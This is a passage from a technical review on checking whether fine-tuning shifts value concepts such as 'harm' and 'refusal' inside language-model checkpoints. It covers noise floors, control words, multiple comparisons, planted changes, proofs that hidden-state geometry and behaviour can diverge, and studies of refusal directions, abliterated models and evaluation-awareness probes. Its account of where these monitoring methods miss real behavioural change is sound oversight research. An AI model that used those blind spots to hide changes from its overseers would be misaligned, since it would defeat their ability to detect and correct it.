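In the example, each half has half as many prompts, which doubles the squared error from 0.25 to 0.5 and gives a reliability of 1/1.5 = 0.67 at both checkpoints. If the cosine between a_0 and b_k is 0.60, the corrected value is 0.60/0.67 = 0.90. Most of the apparent change was noise. Averaging over many random splits makes the result steadier. (The reliability of the full set is 2r/(1 + r), where r is the reliability of the halves. Here that is 0.8, as before.)

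The correction is unstable when reliability is low, because it divides one small, noisy number by another. Adding prompts is a better remedy. The squared error is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so using about 12 times as many would raise the reliability of the full set from 0.8 to 0.98.

The correction also assumes that the errors at the two checkpoints are independent, which is why it compares different halves. Using identical prompts at both checkpoints is still sensible for tracking a concept, because the cosine is then exactly 1 if the model has not changed. But once the model has changed, the shared errors can distort the cosine in either direction. If the true cosine is 0.9 and the error vector does not change, the measured cosine is (0.9 + 0.25)/1.25 = 0.92. If training moves the error vector to an unrelated direction, it falls to 0.9/1.25 = 0.72.

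Splitting the prompts can't reveal an error that all of them share, such as the general difference between Maruyama and Pace's two datasets. A direction could therefore be highly reliable and still partly measure something other than the value concept.

The other methods need their own versions of a comparison without change.

| Method | Comparison that estimates the noise |
|---|---|
| Projection onto a fixed direction | Mean projections of two halves of the neutral prompts at one checkpoint |
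| Procrustes alignment | Aligned cosines after refitting the map on different random halves of the anchors |
| Temporal referencing | Distances after shuffling the answers between rounds and retraining the embedding |
| Neighbour overlap | Neighbour lists from two halves of each word's sentences at one checkpoint |
| CKA and SVCCA | Scores between the starting checkpoint and a copy trained for the same time on harmless data |

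CKA and SVCCA are different because they need the same prompts on both sides, and any checkpoint compared with itself scores 1.

### Control words

Suppose "harm" has a cosine of 0.91 with its starting vector after five rounds of training. Over the same rounds, 100 neutral words average 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.02. "Harm" is one standard deviation below that average. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 16% of neutral words would score that low or lower, so the change in "harm" is unremarkable. If the neutral words had instead averaged 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the same score of 0.91 would stand out, at seven standard deviations below the average.

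Gruppi, Adalı and Chen (2020) used relative scores in *SChME at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, where they judged each word's change by its percentile among all the words that two periods shared. Their experience also shows that relative scores don't measure how much the language changed overall. If a system uses cosine distance alone and marks words above the 75th percentile as changed, it marks a quarter of the vocabulary regardless. Similarly, an unremarkable score for "harm" doesn't prove that it stayed in place, because training may have moved the neutral words just as far.

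The control words have to resemble the value term in every property that affects the noise. *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in detecting semantic change that paired each changed word with a stable one of the same part of speech and a similar change in frequency. For Latin, the stable word's frequency in each period had to be within 3% to 15% of the changed word's. Even after this matching, many systems' scores still depended on frequency, with correlations above 0.8 for some.

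For checkpoints, the researcher should also match the number of tokens in a word, the number of sentences behind each vector and, where possible, the word's frequency in the fine-tuning data. Controls for a concept direction should be about as long as the direction itself. Suppose the direction for harm has length 1, the direction for formality has length 0.5, and both have a prompt error of 0.5. Two estimates of the harm direction then have an expected cosine of 0.8, while two estimates of the formality direction have an expected cosine of 0.5. Formality would look much less stable than harm even if neither had changed.

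### Many terms at many layers

An overseer who tracks 50 value terms at 30 layers makes 1,500 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, about 75 of them will look significant even if nothing has changed, so anyone searching for a striking result will almost always find one.

Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so these false positives tend to appear in several consecutive layers. For example, "loyalty" might appear to shift at every layer from 14 to 21 because of a single chance fluctuation, so the eight results may not be independent confirmations of a change.

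The simplest remedy is to choose one layer in advance, which cuts the expected number of false positives to 2.5. Another is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. The threshold becomes 0.05/1,500, or about 0.00003, which corresponds to four standard deviations. In the earlier example, "harm" would have to score below 0.85 to meet it. But 100 control words are too few to measure how often chance produces a score that extreme, so the calculation relies heavily on the assumption that scores are normally distributed.

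A third option avoids that assumption. At each layer, the researcher measures how far each control word's score is from the layer's average. They then find each word's largest distance across all 30 layers and compare the largest distance for "harm" with those of the control words. Because the control words went through the same search, the comparison accounts for the similarity between layers.

### Repeat runs and harmless training

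Control words can show that "harm" moved unusually far, but not whether the training recipe caused it. To find out, the developer has to repeat the training from the same starting checkpoint with other random seeds, which change the order of the data and, in reinforcement learning, the answers the model samples. Suppose "harm" has a cosine of 0.80 after the original run and between 0.86 and 0.95 after four repeats. The recipe then doesn't reliably produce a shift as large as the original one, though the original shift may still be real, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to release that checkpoint.

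Error bars often leave out variation between training runs. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, report a 95% interval of 2.6% to 4.2% for Gemma's rate of compliance with adversarial harmful prompts after preference optimisation. The interval comes from resampling results, so it doesn't include that variation.

Comparison with a run trained for the same number of steps on harmless data separates the effect of safety data from the effect of training itself. Training itself can account for a large part of a shift. In the trait-space study by Nghiem and colleagues, benign runs drifted up to 72% as far as dangerous ones. The two runs should use the same learning rate, batch size and prompt format. Even then, a model may move less on the harmless data because it already predicts that data well.

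Comparing "harm" with control words within each run helps separate real change from noise. Suppose that after safety training, "harm" scores 0.80 and the control words average 0.90, while after harmless training, the figures are 0.89 and 0.90. "Harm" then scores 0.10 below the control words in the first run and 0.01 below them in the second. The difference between these gaps, 0.09, is a better estimate of the safety data's effect on "harm" than the raw drop from 1 to 0.80.

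### Planted changes

A low noise floor is useful only if the method still detects real changes. Sense injection tests this on historical text, and the overseer can run a similar test on checkpoints by fine-tuning copies of the starting model on examples in which "harm" refers only to physical injury. Giving each copy more of these examples than the last shows how strong a change must be for the method to detect it.

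When the overseer trains a change into the model as a test, they know how much training went into it but not how far the vector should have moved. They can instead rotate the vector for "harm" by a chosen angle after extracting it. The size of the change is then known exactly, but the test leaves out extraction, where much of the noise arises.

The control words in the earlier example have an average score of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so a one-sided test at the 5% level flags any score below about 0.897. If the planted turn is unrelated to the ordinary drift, it multiplies the expected score by the cosine of the turn's angle.

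| Planted turn | Expected score | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 0.92 | 17% |
| 15 degrees | 0.90 | 48% |
| 20 degrees | 0.87 | 88% |
| 30 degrees | 0.81 | Nearly 100% |

A null result would be good evidence against a 30-degree turn but almost no evidence against a 10-degree turn. The stricter threshold for 1,500 comparisons would cut the chance of detecting a 20-degree turn from 88% to about 12%, which is another reason to choose the terms and layers in advance.

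### False alarms in a comparison of measures

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) directly compares the false alarms of several similarity measures and proposes a measure called Shesha. To compare two models, Shesha takes the cosine distance between every pair of prompts in each model and computes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The drift score is one minus that correlation.

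Raju applied it to the final layer of 23 pairs of models, nearly all of them a base model and its instruction-tuned version, using 200 prompts. The average drift was 25.1% with Shesha and 12.9% with CKA. One pair doesn't belong in the comparison because it matches Pythia-1B with a version pre-trained on deduplicated data. That pair had the second-lowest drift by Shesha and the lowest by CKA. One possible reason is that the procedure added a chat template wherever a model had one, so the two models in some of the other pairs may have received different inputs, which would inflate their drift.

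A second set of experiments deliberately damaged models and tested whether drift tracked their loss of accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The measures did about equally well. For 15 language models, the correlation between drift and lost accuracy was 0.915 for Shesha, 0.912 for CKA and 0.903 for Procrustes distance.

Procrustes, CKA and Shesha differed much more in false alarms. When accuracy had fallen by less than one percentage point, Procrustes raised an alarm in 44% of cases, compared with 7.3% for both CKA and Shesha. A figure in the same paper gives 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for Shesha, from 124 observations. Raju attributes the higher Procrustes rate to the way it adds up tiny mismatches over thousands of unimportant dimensions.

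Differences of scale probably account for much of the gap. In a related test on sentence-embedding models, Raju set the alarm threshold at 5% drift for every measure. As noise increased, Procrustes crossed that threshold at a noise level of 0.040, Shesha at 0.123 and CKA at 0.136. A measure that gives higher readings for the same damage will raise more false alarms at a shared threshold. Across all thresholds, however, the AUROC scores were almost identical, at 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. Shesha did slightly better when thresholds allowed 5% false alarms, catching 90.2% of the damaged cases compared with 85.4% for Procrustes. Researchers therefore have little reason to abandon Procrustes, but they need to base its threshold on its own noise floor.

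The same caution applies to the claim that Shesha is nearly twice as sensitive as CKA, since 25.1% and 12.9% are on different scales. The paper's likelier explanation for Shesha's advantage is that CKA depends mostly on the few directions with the most variance. The paper also attributes the advantage partly to CKA's inability to detect rotations, but Shesha's drift score can't detect them either, because it uses cosine distances between whole vectors, which rotations leave unchanged. Another version of Shesha, which splits a single model's coordinates into two halves and compares them, can detect rotations.

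This study has a single author, and most of the damage was artificial: random noise, rounded weights and added low-rank changes. Accuracy on film reviews is also a poor stand-in for a value concept. A checkpoint could keep its accuracy while its concept of harm narrowed, and an alarm about that change would count as false in this study.

### Agreement with human judgement

Researchers who study how word meanings change over time can check their methods against people's judgements. The SemEval-2020 competition covered 37 English, 48 German, 40 Latin and 31 Swedish words, each in an earlier and a later collection of texts. For the three modern languages, annotators read pairs of sentences containing the same word and rated how closely the two meanings were related, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). Schlechtweg and colleagues used about 100,000 of these ratings to group the sentences by sense,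 then compared how often each sense occurred in the two periods.

Thirty-three teams submitted 186 sets of predictions. The first task was to decide whether each word had gained or lost a sense, and the second was to rank the words by how much they had changed. A word could count as unchanged in the first task and strongly changed in the second. The German word "Eintagsfliege", for example, had the same two main senses in both periods, but the less common one became dominant. The teams' ranks in the two tasks were only weakly correlated (0.22).

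The best average accuracy in the first task was 68.7%, compared with 57.6% for answering "no change" for every word. The winners, Pražák, Přibáň and colleagues (2020, *UWB at SemEval-2020 Task 1*), mapped one period's embeddings onto the other's with canonical correlation and an orthogonal transformation, then measured cosines. They counted a word as changed if its score was above the average. They classified 23 of 37 English words correctly, two more than answering "no change" every time, and did worse than that baseline in Swedish. In the ranking task, the best average correlation with the human ranking was 0.527. The leading systems all used word embeddings with one vector per word. Some used Procrustes alignment and others used temporal referencing, so neither approach to alignment clearly won.

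Later methods do better. *ReFRAME or Remain* by Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) lists a correlation of 0.757 on the English ranking for XL-Lexeme, a model trained to compare uses of a word, compared with 0.436 for the best English result in the competition.

All these figures are imprecise because the word lists are short. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, a critique of the benchmark, Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) calculate that a correlation of 0.5 on 37 words has a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.71. By the same formula, XL-Lexeme's interval runs from 0.57 to 0.87. They also counted 212 scanning errors in the first 100 lines of the earlier Swedish texts and found that many English examples of the noun "land" were really the verb. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, with overall scores of 0.52 to 0.60.

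No comparable benchmark seems to exist for checkpoints, so nobody knows how often any of these methods is right about a value concept. Building one would also be harder, because people can judge whether a word means the same thing in two old sentences but can't make that judgment from hidden states. The correct answers would have to come from planted changes or from tests of each checkpoint's behavior.

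## Why geometry and behaviour can come apart

Behavioural tests could check a measured shift in a model's vectors only if such shifts came with changes in what the model does, which is not mathematically guaranteed. Two checkpoints can give the same answers even though they represent prompts very differently, and their answers can also differ when their representations are almost identical.

### Different vectors, same answers

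A language model's next-token scores are Wh, where h is the final hidden state and W is the output matrix, and a fixed formula turns them into probabilities. Now take any invertible matrix A, multiply every final hidden state by A and replace W with WA⁻¹. The scores become

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh

so every output stays the same.

Suppose a request for a poison has the hidden state (1, 1) and a request for a recipe has (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. Stretching the first axis tenfold turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1) and raises their cosine to 99/101, or about 0.98. Before the stretch, an output row of (2, 3) for "Sorry" gives the poison request a score of 5 and the recipe request a score of −1. Dividing the row's first entry by ten gives (0.2, 3), which keeps the scores at 5 and −1 after the stretch. The model's answers are exactly the same, although someone who saw only the hidden states would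 think it had almost stopped distinguishing poisons from recipes.

If an invertible matrix A changes the basis of the hidden states, a concept direction d becomes Ad and a token's output row w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw, so their dot product w·d stays the same. This product measures how much the token's score rises when the hidden state moves by d, so it tracks behaviour more closely than the direction alone. At earlier layers, the gradient of the token's score replaces w.

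### What normalisation and shared lineage rule out

With normalisation between layers, the next layer's weights can't compensate for most stretches of the representation space. For example, a stretch might turn (1, 0) into (10, 0) and leave (0, 1) unchanged. RMSNorm maps (1, 0) and (10, 0) to the same vector, because they differ only in length. If the next weights divide the first coordinate by ten to compensate, their output for (10, 0) is a tenth of the original output for (1, 0), while their output for (0, 1) stays the same.

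Rotating the hidden states can still leave behaviour unchanged, as in *QuaRot*, but *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, points out that the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix must all share the same rotation. Each layer adds its result to a running total that later layers read, so a layer with its own rotation would add vectors in the wrong coordinates. A rotation that appears only in layers 20 to 26 is therefore not one of those that preserve behaviour. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that the same symmetry can also map hidden states into a space with more dimensions without changing what the model computes.

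RMSNorm's learned gains can still stretch the representation space just after a normalisation step. Multiplying the first coordinate's gain by ten and dividing the weights applied to that coordinate by ten changes no output. A researcher who takes hidden states after the final normalisation could therefore find the same stretch as in the poison example.

*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* shows that a model's coordinates can change with almost no effect on its outputs. In seven real models, randomly reordering the coordinates, flipping their signs where the normalisation allowed it, and adjusting the weights to match changed no output score by more than about 0.0001. In a related test, steering directions kept their effects, although their ten largest coordinates were in different positions.

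Fine-tuning rarely seems to rearrange a model's coordinates. The paper reports that 96.2% to 100% of coordinates kept their inherited places in models fine-tuned from the same base, but that only 0.5% to 3.1% could be reliably matched between models from separate pre-training runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5.

### Nearly the same outputs, unrelated hidden states

Successive checkpoints usually have similar but not identical outputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether similar outputs require similar representations. They considered models that, like standard language models, give token y after text x a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the final hidden state and g(y) is the token's output vector.

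They also assumed "diversity", which means that the hidden states and the output vectors each span all M dimensions of the space. An earlier theorem implies that, under this assumption, if two models give identical probabilities for every text, their final hidden states can differ only by an invertible linear map, such as multiplication by A in the poison example.

This conclusion fails when the probabilities are only nearly identical. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

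KL(p‖p′) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p′(y))

averaged over texts. Nielsen and colleagues proved that, however small a divergence one demands, two models exist that meet the demand and whose hidden states are far from any linear relation. The proof requires at least one more token than there are dimensions.

A small version of their construction has four possible replies in two dimensions. The table gives each model's hidden state for prompts that call for each reply. In each model, the reply's output vector points in the same direction as that hidden state and has length 10.

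| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Warn | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Comply | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Ask a question | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

No linear map turns one column into the other, because "refuse" and "comply" are opposites in model 1 and at right angles in model 2. Yet both models give the right reply a probability of 99.99%, and the divergence between them is only 0.0005. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the hidden states stayed at or below 0.001.

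The two models in the table do behave differently in rare cases. On a prompt that calls for refusal, model 1 complies about twice in a billion attempts and model 2 about once in 22,000. This difference barely affects the divergence, which weights each reply by its probability. Across a million such prompts, however, model 2 would comply about 45 times and model 1 almost certainly never. Dissimilar hidden states can therefore indicate a rare difference in behaviour that an average comparison of outputs would miss.

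The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in two image classifiers with two-dimensional hidden states. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses, yet their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18. But the divergence between the two was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly the same even though they performed about equally well.

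Models with close outputs do have similar representations if the measure of closeness gives improbable outputs enough weight. Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance that compares log probabilities and depends on the label for which the two models differ most. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the models' representations, measured from 0 (equivalent) to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.00012. Their image classifiers were not close enough for the bound to be informative.

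Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance d, based on the squared differences between two models' token scores. A small d guarantees a high canonical correlation and helps to preserve concepts that a linear probe can read. The KL divergence limits d only if neither model gives any token a probability below some τ:

d² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) · KL

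For 100,000 tokens and a τ of one in ten million, a divergence of 0.001 still allows a typical difference of 10 in each token's score. The largest difference that τ permits is about 16, so the bound rules out very little.

The 2026 paper also reports experiments in which small image models learned to imitate a larger one. When training minimised the KL divergence, the small model could match the larger one's predictions but lose concepts that a linear probe could read in the original. Training the small model to match the larger one's scores preserved these concepts better. Developers often add a KL penalty during reinforcement learning to keep a model close to its starting checkpoint, but that penalty alone doesn't guarantee that the harm direction survives. The proofs in both papers cover only the final hidden state.

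### Similar vectors, different answers

Suppose a borderline request has the hidden state (1, 0.01), and the model computes a refusal score by multiplying the second coordinate by 100. The score is 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance of refusal. If training moves the state to (1, −0.01), the score becomes −1 and the chance falls to 27%, although the cosine similarity between the two states is 0.9998.

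The same reversal can happen without any movement. If the hidden state stays at (1, 0.01) and training changes the weight from 100 to −100, the chance of refusal again falls to 27%, but every measure that compares hidden states gives perfect similarity. Laubrock's OLMo 2 results, in which the answers changed much more than the representations, could come from either mechanism. Projecting hidden states onto the direction that the later layers use would reveal the small movement, but detecting the changed weight requires examining the later layers.

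### A network simple enough to solve

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out all the ways a two-layer linear network can solve a task. For input x, such a network has hidden state W₁x and output W₂W₁x. Although it can only learn linear functions, it has the same freedom as in the poison example, since replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹, for any invertible matrix G, changes no output.

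If the network only has to fit its training data, its hidden states can take almost any arrangement. Braun and colleagues illustrated this by choosing weights that arranged the hidden states in the shape of an elephant. We can then infer little about the task from the table of dot products between hidden states, which CKA compares. If the solution must also keep the weights as small as possible, the training data determine this table completely, and the hidden states can differ only by a rotation or reflection. The same is true if it must minimise the combined size of the hidden states and output weights.

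In one experiment, a network's weights wandered at random among solutions with the same output. A linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden states soon stopped working, although the network's answers never changed. So if a probe for harm loses accuracy at later checkpoints, that is not by itself evidence that the model behaves differently. Networks with the same hidden states can also compute different functions if their output weights differ.

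Random errors in the weights remove much of this freedom. In a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both multiply the input by 1. Adding independent errors of variance σ² to the two weights gives the output, for an input of 1, an error variance of about

σ²(w₁² + w₂²)

which is 2σ² for the first pair and 100σ² for the second. The tenfold stretch costs nothing while the weights are exact, but makes the network 50 times more sensitive to errors in them. In the full two-layer network, with suitably scaled errors, the expected loss grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where the columns of X are the inputs. Minimising this sum leaves only rotations and reflections free.

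Errors in the inputs pass through the product W₂W₁, which is the same for every version of the function, so they don't restrict how the hidden states are arranged. Good performance on new data doesn't restrict the arrangement either.

Braun and colleagues found a similar result in nonlinear networks that classify handwritten digits. They reshaped the hidden states of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. In separate tests, they rescaled hidden units or added redundant ones while keeping the network's function exactly the same. The altered networks generally lost accuracy faster when random errors were added to their weights.

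If noisy training or penalties on large weights constrain large language models in a similar way, their representations should be less arbitrary than the invertible-map argument suggests. That would also be a reason to prefer measures such as CKA and Procrustes, which ignore rotations but detect uneven stretching. But the proof covers only two-layer linear networks, and Braun and colleagues caution that robustness is a tendency of some training methods rather than a general law.

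### What a decoder could extract

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) appear to contradict all this in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, where they argue that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but not the reverse.

Their result depends on how they define the two terms. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two models' representations of an input X. They count as representationally similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks:

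I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

Here I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) is the information that Z₂ adds about the input X beyond what Z₁ provides. Functional similarity replaces X with the correct answer Y to some task. If the input determines the correct answer, two representations with the same information about the input must also have the same information about the answer. The reverse fails because two models can both keep the information needed for the task but discard different irrelevant details.

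Almudévar and Ortega extended this argument to decoders of limited power, such as linear ones, and tested it on 58 vision models, none of them transformers. As representational similarity approached its maximum, the chance of high functional similarity approached 100%, but high functional similarity was also common when representational similarity was low.

The guarantee covers what a decoder could extract from the hidden states, but not what the model's own later layers do with them. If two checkpoints have the same hidden states but one has its refusal weights reversed, a decoder can still separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly in both. The checkpoints count as functionally similar even though one answers the requests that the other refuses. Almudévar and Ortega note that the definition doesn't require the actual output layers to make identical predictions.

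Their practical test has the same limit. It converts one model's hidden states into the other's format, passes them to the other model's output layer, and divides the resulting accuracy by that layer's accuracy on its own model's hidden states. It repeats this in the opposite direction. Each ratio compares an output layer with itself, so neither shows whether the two models give the same answers. Laubrock's hybrids come closer to showing this because they join the layers without a trained converter.

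The framework helps in choosing labels for a test. Similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any task that merges its categories. If two checkpoints contain the same information about whether a request involves fraud, humiliation or injury, they also contain the same information about whether it involves at least one of the three. The reverse doesn't hold, so a test with only the labels "harmful" and "harmless" could miss that a checkpoint's concept of harm had narrowed to physical injury.

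### A bound on the average loss

Lin and Sun connect geometry to a model's actual output layer in *PRISM*, a 2026 paper unrelated to the study of reinforcement learning with the same name. They compare a base model T with a modified version P. Each model's risk R is its average loss, where the loss for a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the two models use the same coordinates, the change in risk satisfies

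|R_T − R_P| ≤ K√((ρ_T − ρ_P)² + 2ρ_Tρ_P(1 − Ω)) + √2 ‖Σ^½(H_T − H_P)‖

The bound has three parts:

- **Scale**, (ρ_T − ρ_P)², compares the typical lengths of the two models' final hidden states.
- **Shape**, 2ρ_Tρ_P(1 − Ω), measures how far the states have turned or rearranged themselves. Ω is an average cosine between matching hidden states that gives longer states more weight.
- **Head** compares the output matrices H_T and H_P. The covariance matrix Σ gives more weight to differences in directions that the hidden states actually use.

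Scale and shape add up to the average squared distance between matching hidden states, split as in ‖a − b‖² = (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² + 2‖a‖‖b‖(1 − cos(a, b)). The constant K, which converts distance into loss, is the largest distance between any two tokens' output vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, K is 2.61. That model's final hidden states have a typical length of 139 on one benchmark, so rotating a state of that length by one degree moves it about 2.4 units. In the worst case, this can change the odds between two tokens from even to about 560 to 1.

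Lin and Sun fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and separately on BBQ, a test of social bias. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and measured the change in loss on five benchmarks of knowledge, reading and mathematics. The bound's ranking of the checkpoints had an average correlation of 0.831 with their ranking by loss change. The average for the TruthfulQA run alone was 0.958, which implies about 0.70 for BBQ. Drift and forgetting tend to grow during a run, so any measure that rises with the number of steps would rank the checkpoints fairly well. The fine-tuning left the output matrix unchanged, so this experiment didn't test the head term.

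The geometry was most useful when there was little data. In a test on Llama, the bound computed from eight text sequences reproduced the ranking from the full set with a correlation of about 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the loss measured on the same eight. With full data, the bound ranked compressed models about as well as CKA and SVCCA.

The bound is far too loose to predict the size of a change. For a 16-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B, it allowed the loss on one benchmark to change by up to 6.09, but the actual change was 0.0017. The bound is loose partly because K reflects the worst case for every token, and partly because the risk is an average, so increases in loss on some tokens cancel decreases on others.

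Averaging also makes the bound a poor guide to rare, value-laden cases. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a dangerous request, and training raises the loss on the safe reply by 5, which cuts its probability from 99% to 0.7%. The average loss rises by only 0.0005, less than a third of the difference between Llama and its 16-bit copy. A bound of 6.09 on the average would allow a change of up to 60,900 on such a rare group, so it doesn't restrict behaviour there.

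An overseer could compute the bound using only dangerous requests, since it holds for any set of texts. But Lin and Sun didn't test it on such requests, and they measured the probability of replies they supplied themselves. A model can become less likely to give one particular refusal because it now words its refusals differently.

### Inferences from a measured shift

Two checkpoints are certain to give a prompt identical output probabilities if they have identical hidden states at some layer, at every token position of the prompt, and identical weights above that layer. No other simple inference from hidden states to answers is certain. The guarantee can be useful when a developer trains only the lower layers, because any change in the answers must show up in the hidden states that those layers pass upwards. It no longer holds when training also changes the layers above.

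| Finding | What it supports | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The harm direction has turned | The model's coordinates or its representation of harm have changed | Its answers about harm have changed |
| The harm direction has stayed in place | The distinction between the two sets of prompts lies along the same axis | Later layers use that distinction as before |
| Each checkpoint's hidden states can be reconstructed from the other's | A decoder could extract the same information from both | The checkpoints give the same answers |
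| The output probabilities are identical for every text | An invertible linear map connects the final hidden states, given diversity | Cosines between concepts are the same |
| The average KL divergence on a test set is small | The most likely outputs are similar on texts like those | The representations are similar, or dangerous outputs are equally rare |

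## Whether measured shifts predict behaviour

In theory, a model's geometry can change without a matching change in its behaviour, and vice versa, but only experiments can show how often this happens in real models. The results for value concepts are mixed. In a comparison of 20 public models, the refusal direction was a poor guide to overall damage. Other studies have used hidden states to predict which values training will change, with moderate success.

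### Refusal directions in public models

Published fine-tunes of open models give researchers many pairs of checkpoints with a shared lineage. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared 20 such fine-tunes from four Llama and Qwen families with the official instruction-tuned model of each family. For each pair, they extracted a refusal direction from both models at one middle layer and computed the cosine between the two directions. They also ran the models on 15 benchmarks, grouped into four scores: resistance to harmful requests, resistance to requests for help with cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability.

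Among the eight models in the Llama 3.2 1B family, the cosines ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. Their rank correlation with the average loss across the four scores was −0.45. Adding the four smaller Qwen models weakened the correlation to −0.23, and across all 20 models it was no stronger than 0.3. Han and Takahashi conclude that the cosine should not be used to decide whether a model is fit to deploy.

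The table gives six of the models, with each score's change from the official model in percentage points. Negative numbers are worse.

| Model | Cosine | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | 0.18 | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| code-instruct (Llama) | 0.41 | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | 0.71 | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
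| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | 0.97 | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | 0.98 | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Abliterated (Llama) | 1.00 | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |

An average of four scores is a poor test of a refusal direction because it can hide large changes in refusal. Qwen3-1.7B-FC, which its developers trained to call software tools, lost only 0.9 points on average, even though it refused far more often. The extra refusals raised its scores on harmful requests and lowered them on harmless ones, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

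The score for harmful requests is a more natural comparison. Han and Takahashi don't report how it relates to the cosine, but their tables imply a rank correlation of about −0.8 between the cosine and the drop in this score for the eight Llama models. Including the four smaller Qwen models weakens the correlation to about −0.5. The refusal direction may therefore be more strongly linked to refusal than their headline result suggests, although eight models are too few to establish this.

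Noise in both the behaviour grades and the measured shifts probably weakens the correlations. Three AI judges graded the answers, and any two of them agreed on only 36% to 53% of a large sample. For several models, choosing a different layer or averaging over more tokens changed the cosine by about 0.5, even though the models' behaviour was the same.

Some of the high cosines are still hard to reconcile with the models' behaviour. Sushi-Coder, a model fine-tuned for competitive programming, got worse on all four scores, even though its refusal direction barely changed and the distance between its harmful and harmless prompts was 95% of the official model's. A Qwen model trained to comply with harmful requests was bound to have a cosine of 1.00, because the training changed only layers 48 to 63 and the researchers measured the direction at layer 28.

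Han and Takahashi also compared the changes in the smaller models' weights with the official model's refusal direction. The overlap was about 0.022, roughly what a random direction would give, so most of the change from fine-tuning lay outside the single direction the cosine tracks.

### Stable directions that models use differently

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studies the released checkpoints of a small OLMo 2 model. The refusal directions stayed closely aligned from supervised fine-tuning onwards, but their causal effect on refusals differed between stages. The comparison doesn't isolate what any single stage contributed.

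Labunets also gives a reason to doubt that a refusal direction mainly represents harm. Suppose training teaches the model to answer a harmful prompt with a refusal whose first token is r. For that token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the final hidden state is

g = −w_r + Wp

where w_r is the output vector of token r, p holds the model's current token probabilities and Wp is the average output vector under those probabilities. A training step tends to move the hidden state against the gradient, and so towards w_r. If most refusals in the data start with "I'm sorry", training pushes the hidden states of very different harmful prompts towards the same output vector. The refusal direction then partly reflects how refusals begin. A later stage that changed the usual opening could turn the direction without changing which requests the model refuses.

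A direction can also be stable for a concept that has little to do with values. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In two Olmo models, the probe directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and the final reasoning stage had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. Their cosines with the base model's direction were 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. A harm direction that barely moves after supervised fine-tuning may therefore reflect a general pattern, and its stability would be weak evidence that later training did not change the concept of harm.

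In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly keeps a model's existing features and changes when they are active. They offer this as an explanation for how behaviour can change so much when representations look familiar. They found the features using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each vector is a feature, and many correspond to recognisable ideas. Their dictionaries had 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at once.

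They trained these dictionaries on six base models and then applied them to the chat versions. The share of variance that the dictionaries failed to explain rose by only 7 to 8 percentage points, mostly because the chat data differed from the original training text. The hidden states had often changed more than you would expect from this small rise. At the middle layers, 17.1% of tokens had a cosine similarity below 0.9 between their base and chat hidden states. For tokens like these, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

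A large dictionary can approximate many vectors, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that fine-tuning created nothing new. Dictionaries trained on the chat models did somewhat better, even though their training used only a quarter as much text.

The researchers then tested refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They selected the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful prompts, once from the base model's hidden states and once from the chat model's, and rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction from each set. The two sets shared only five features.

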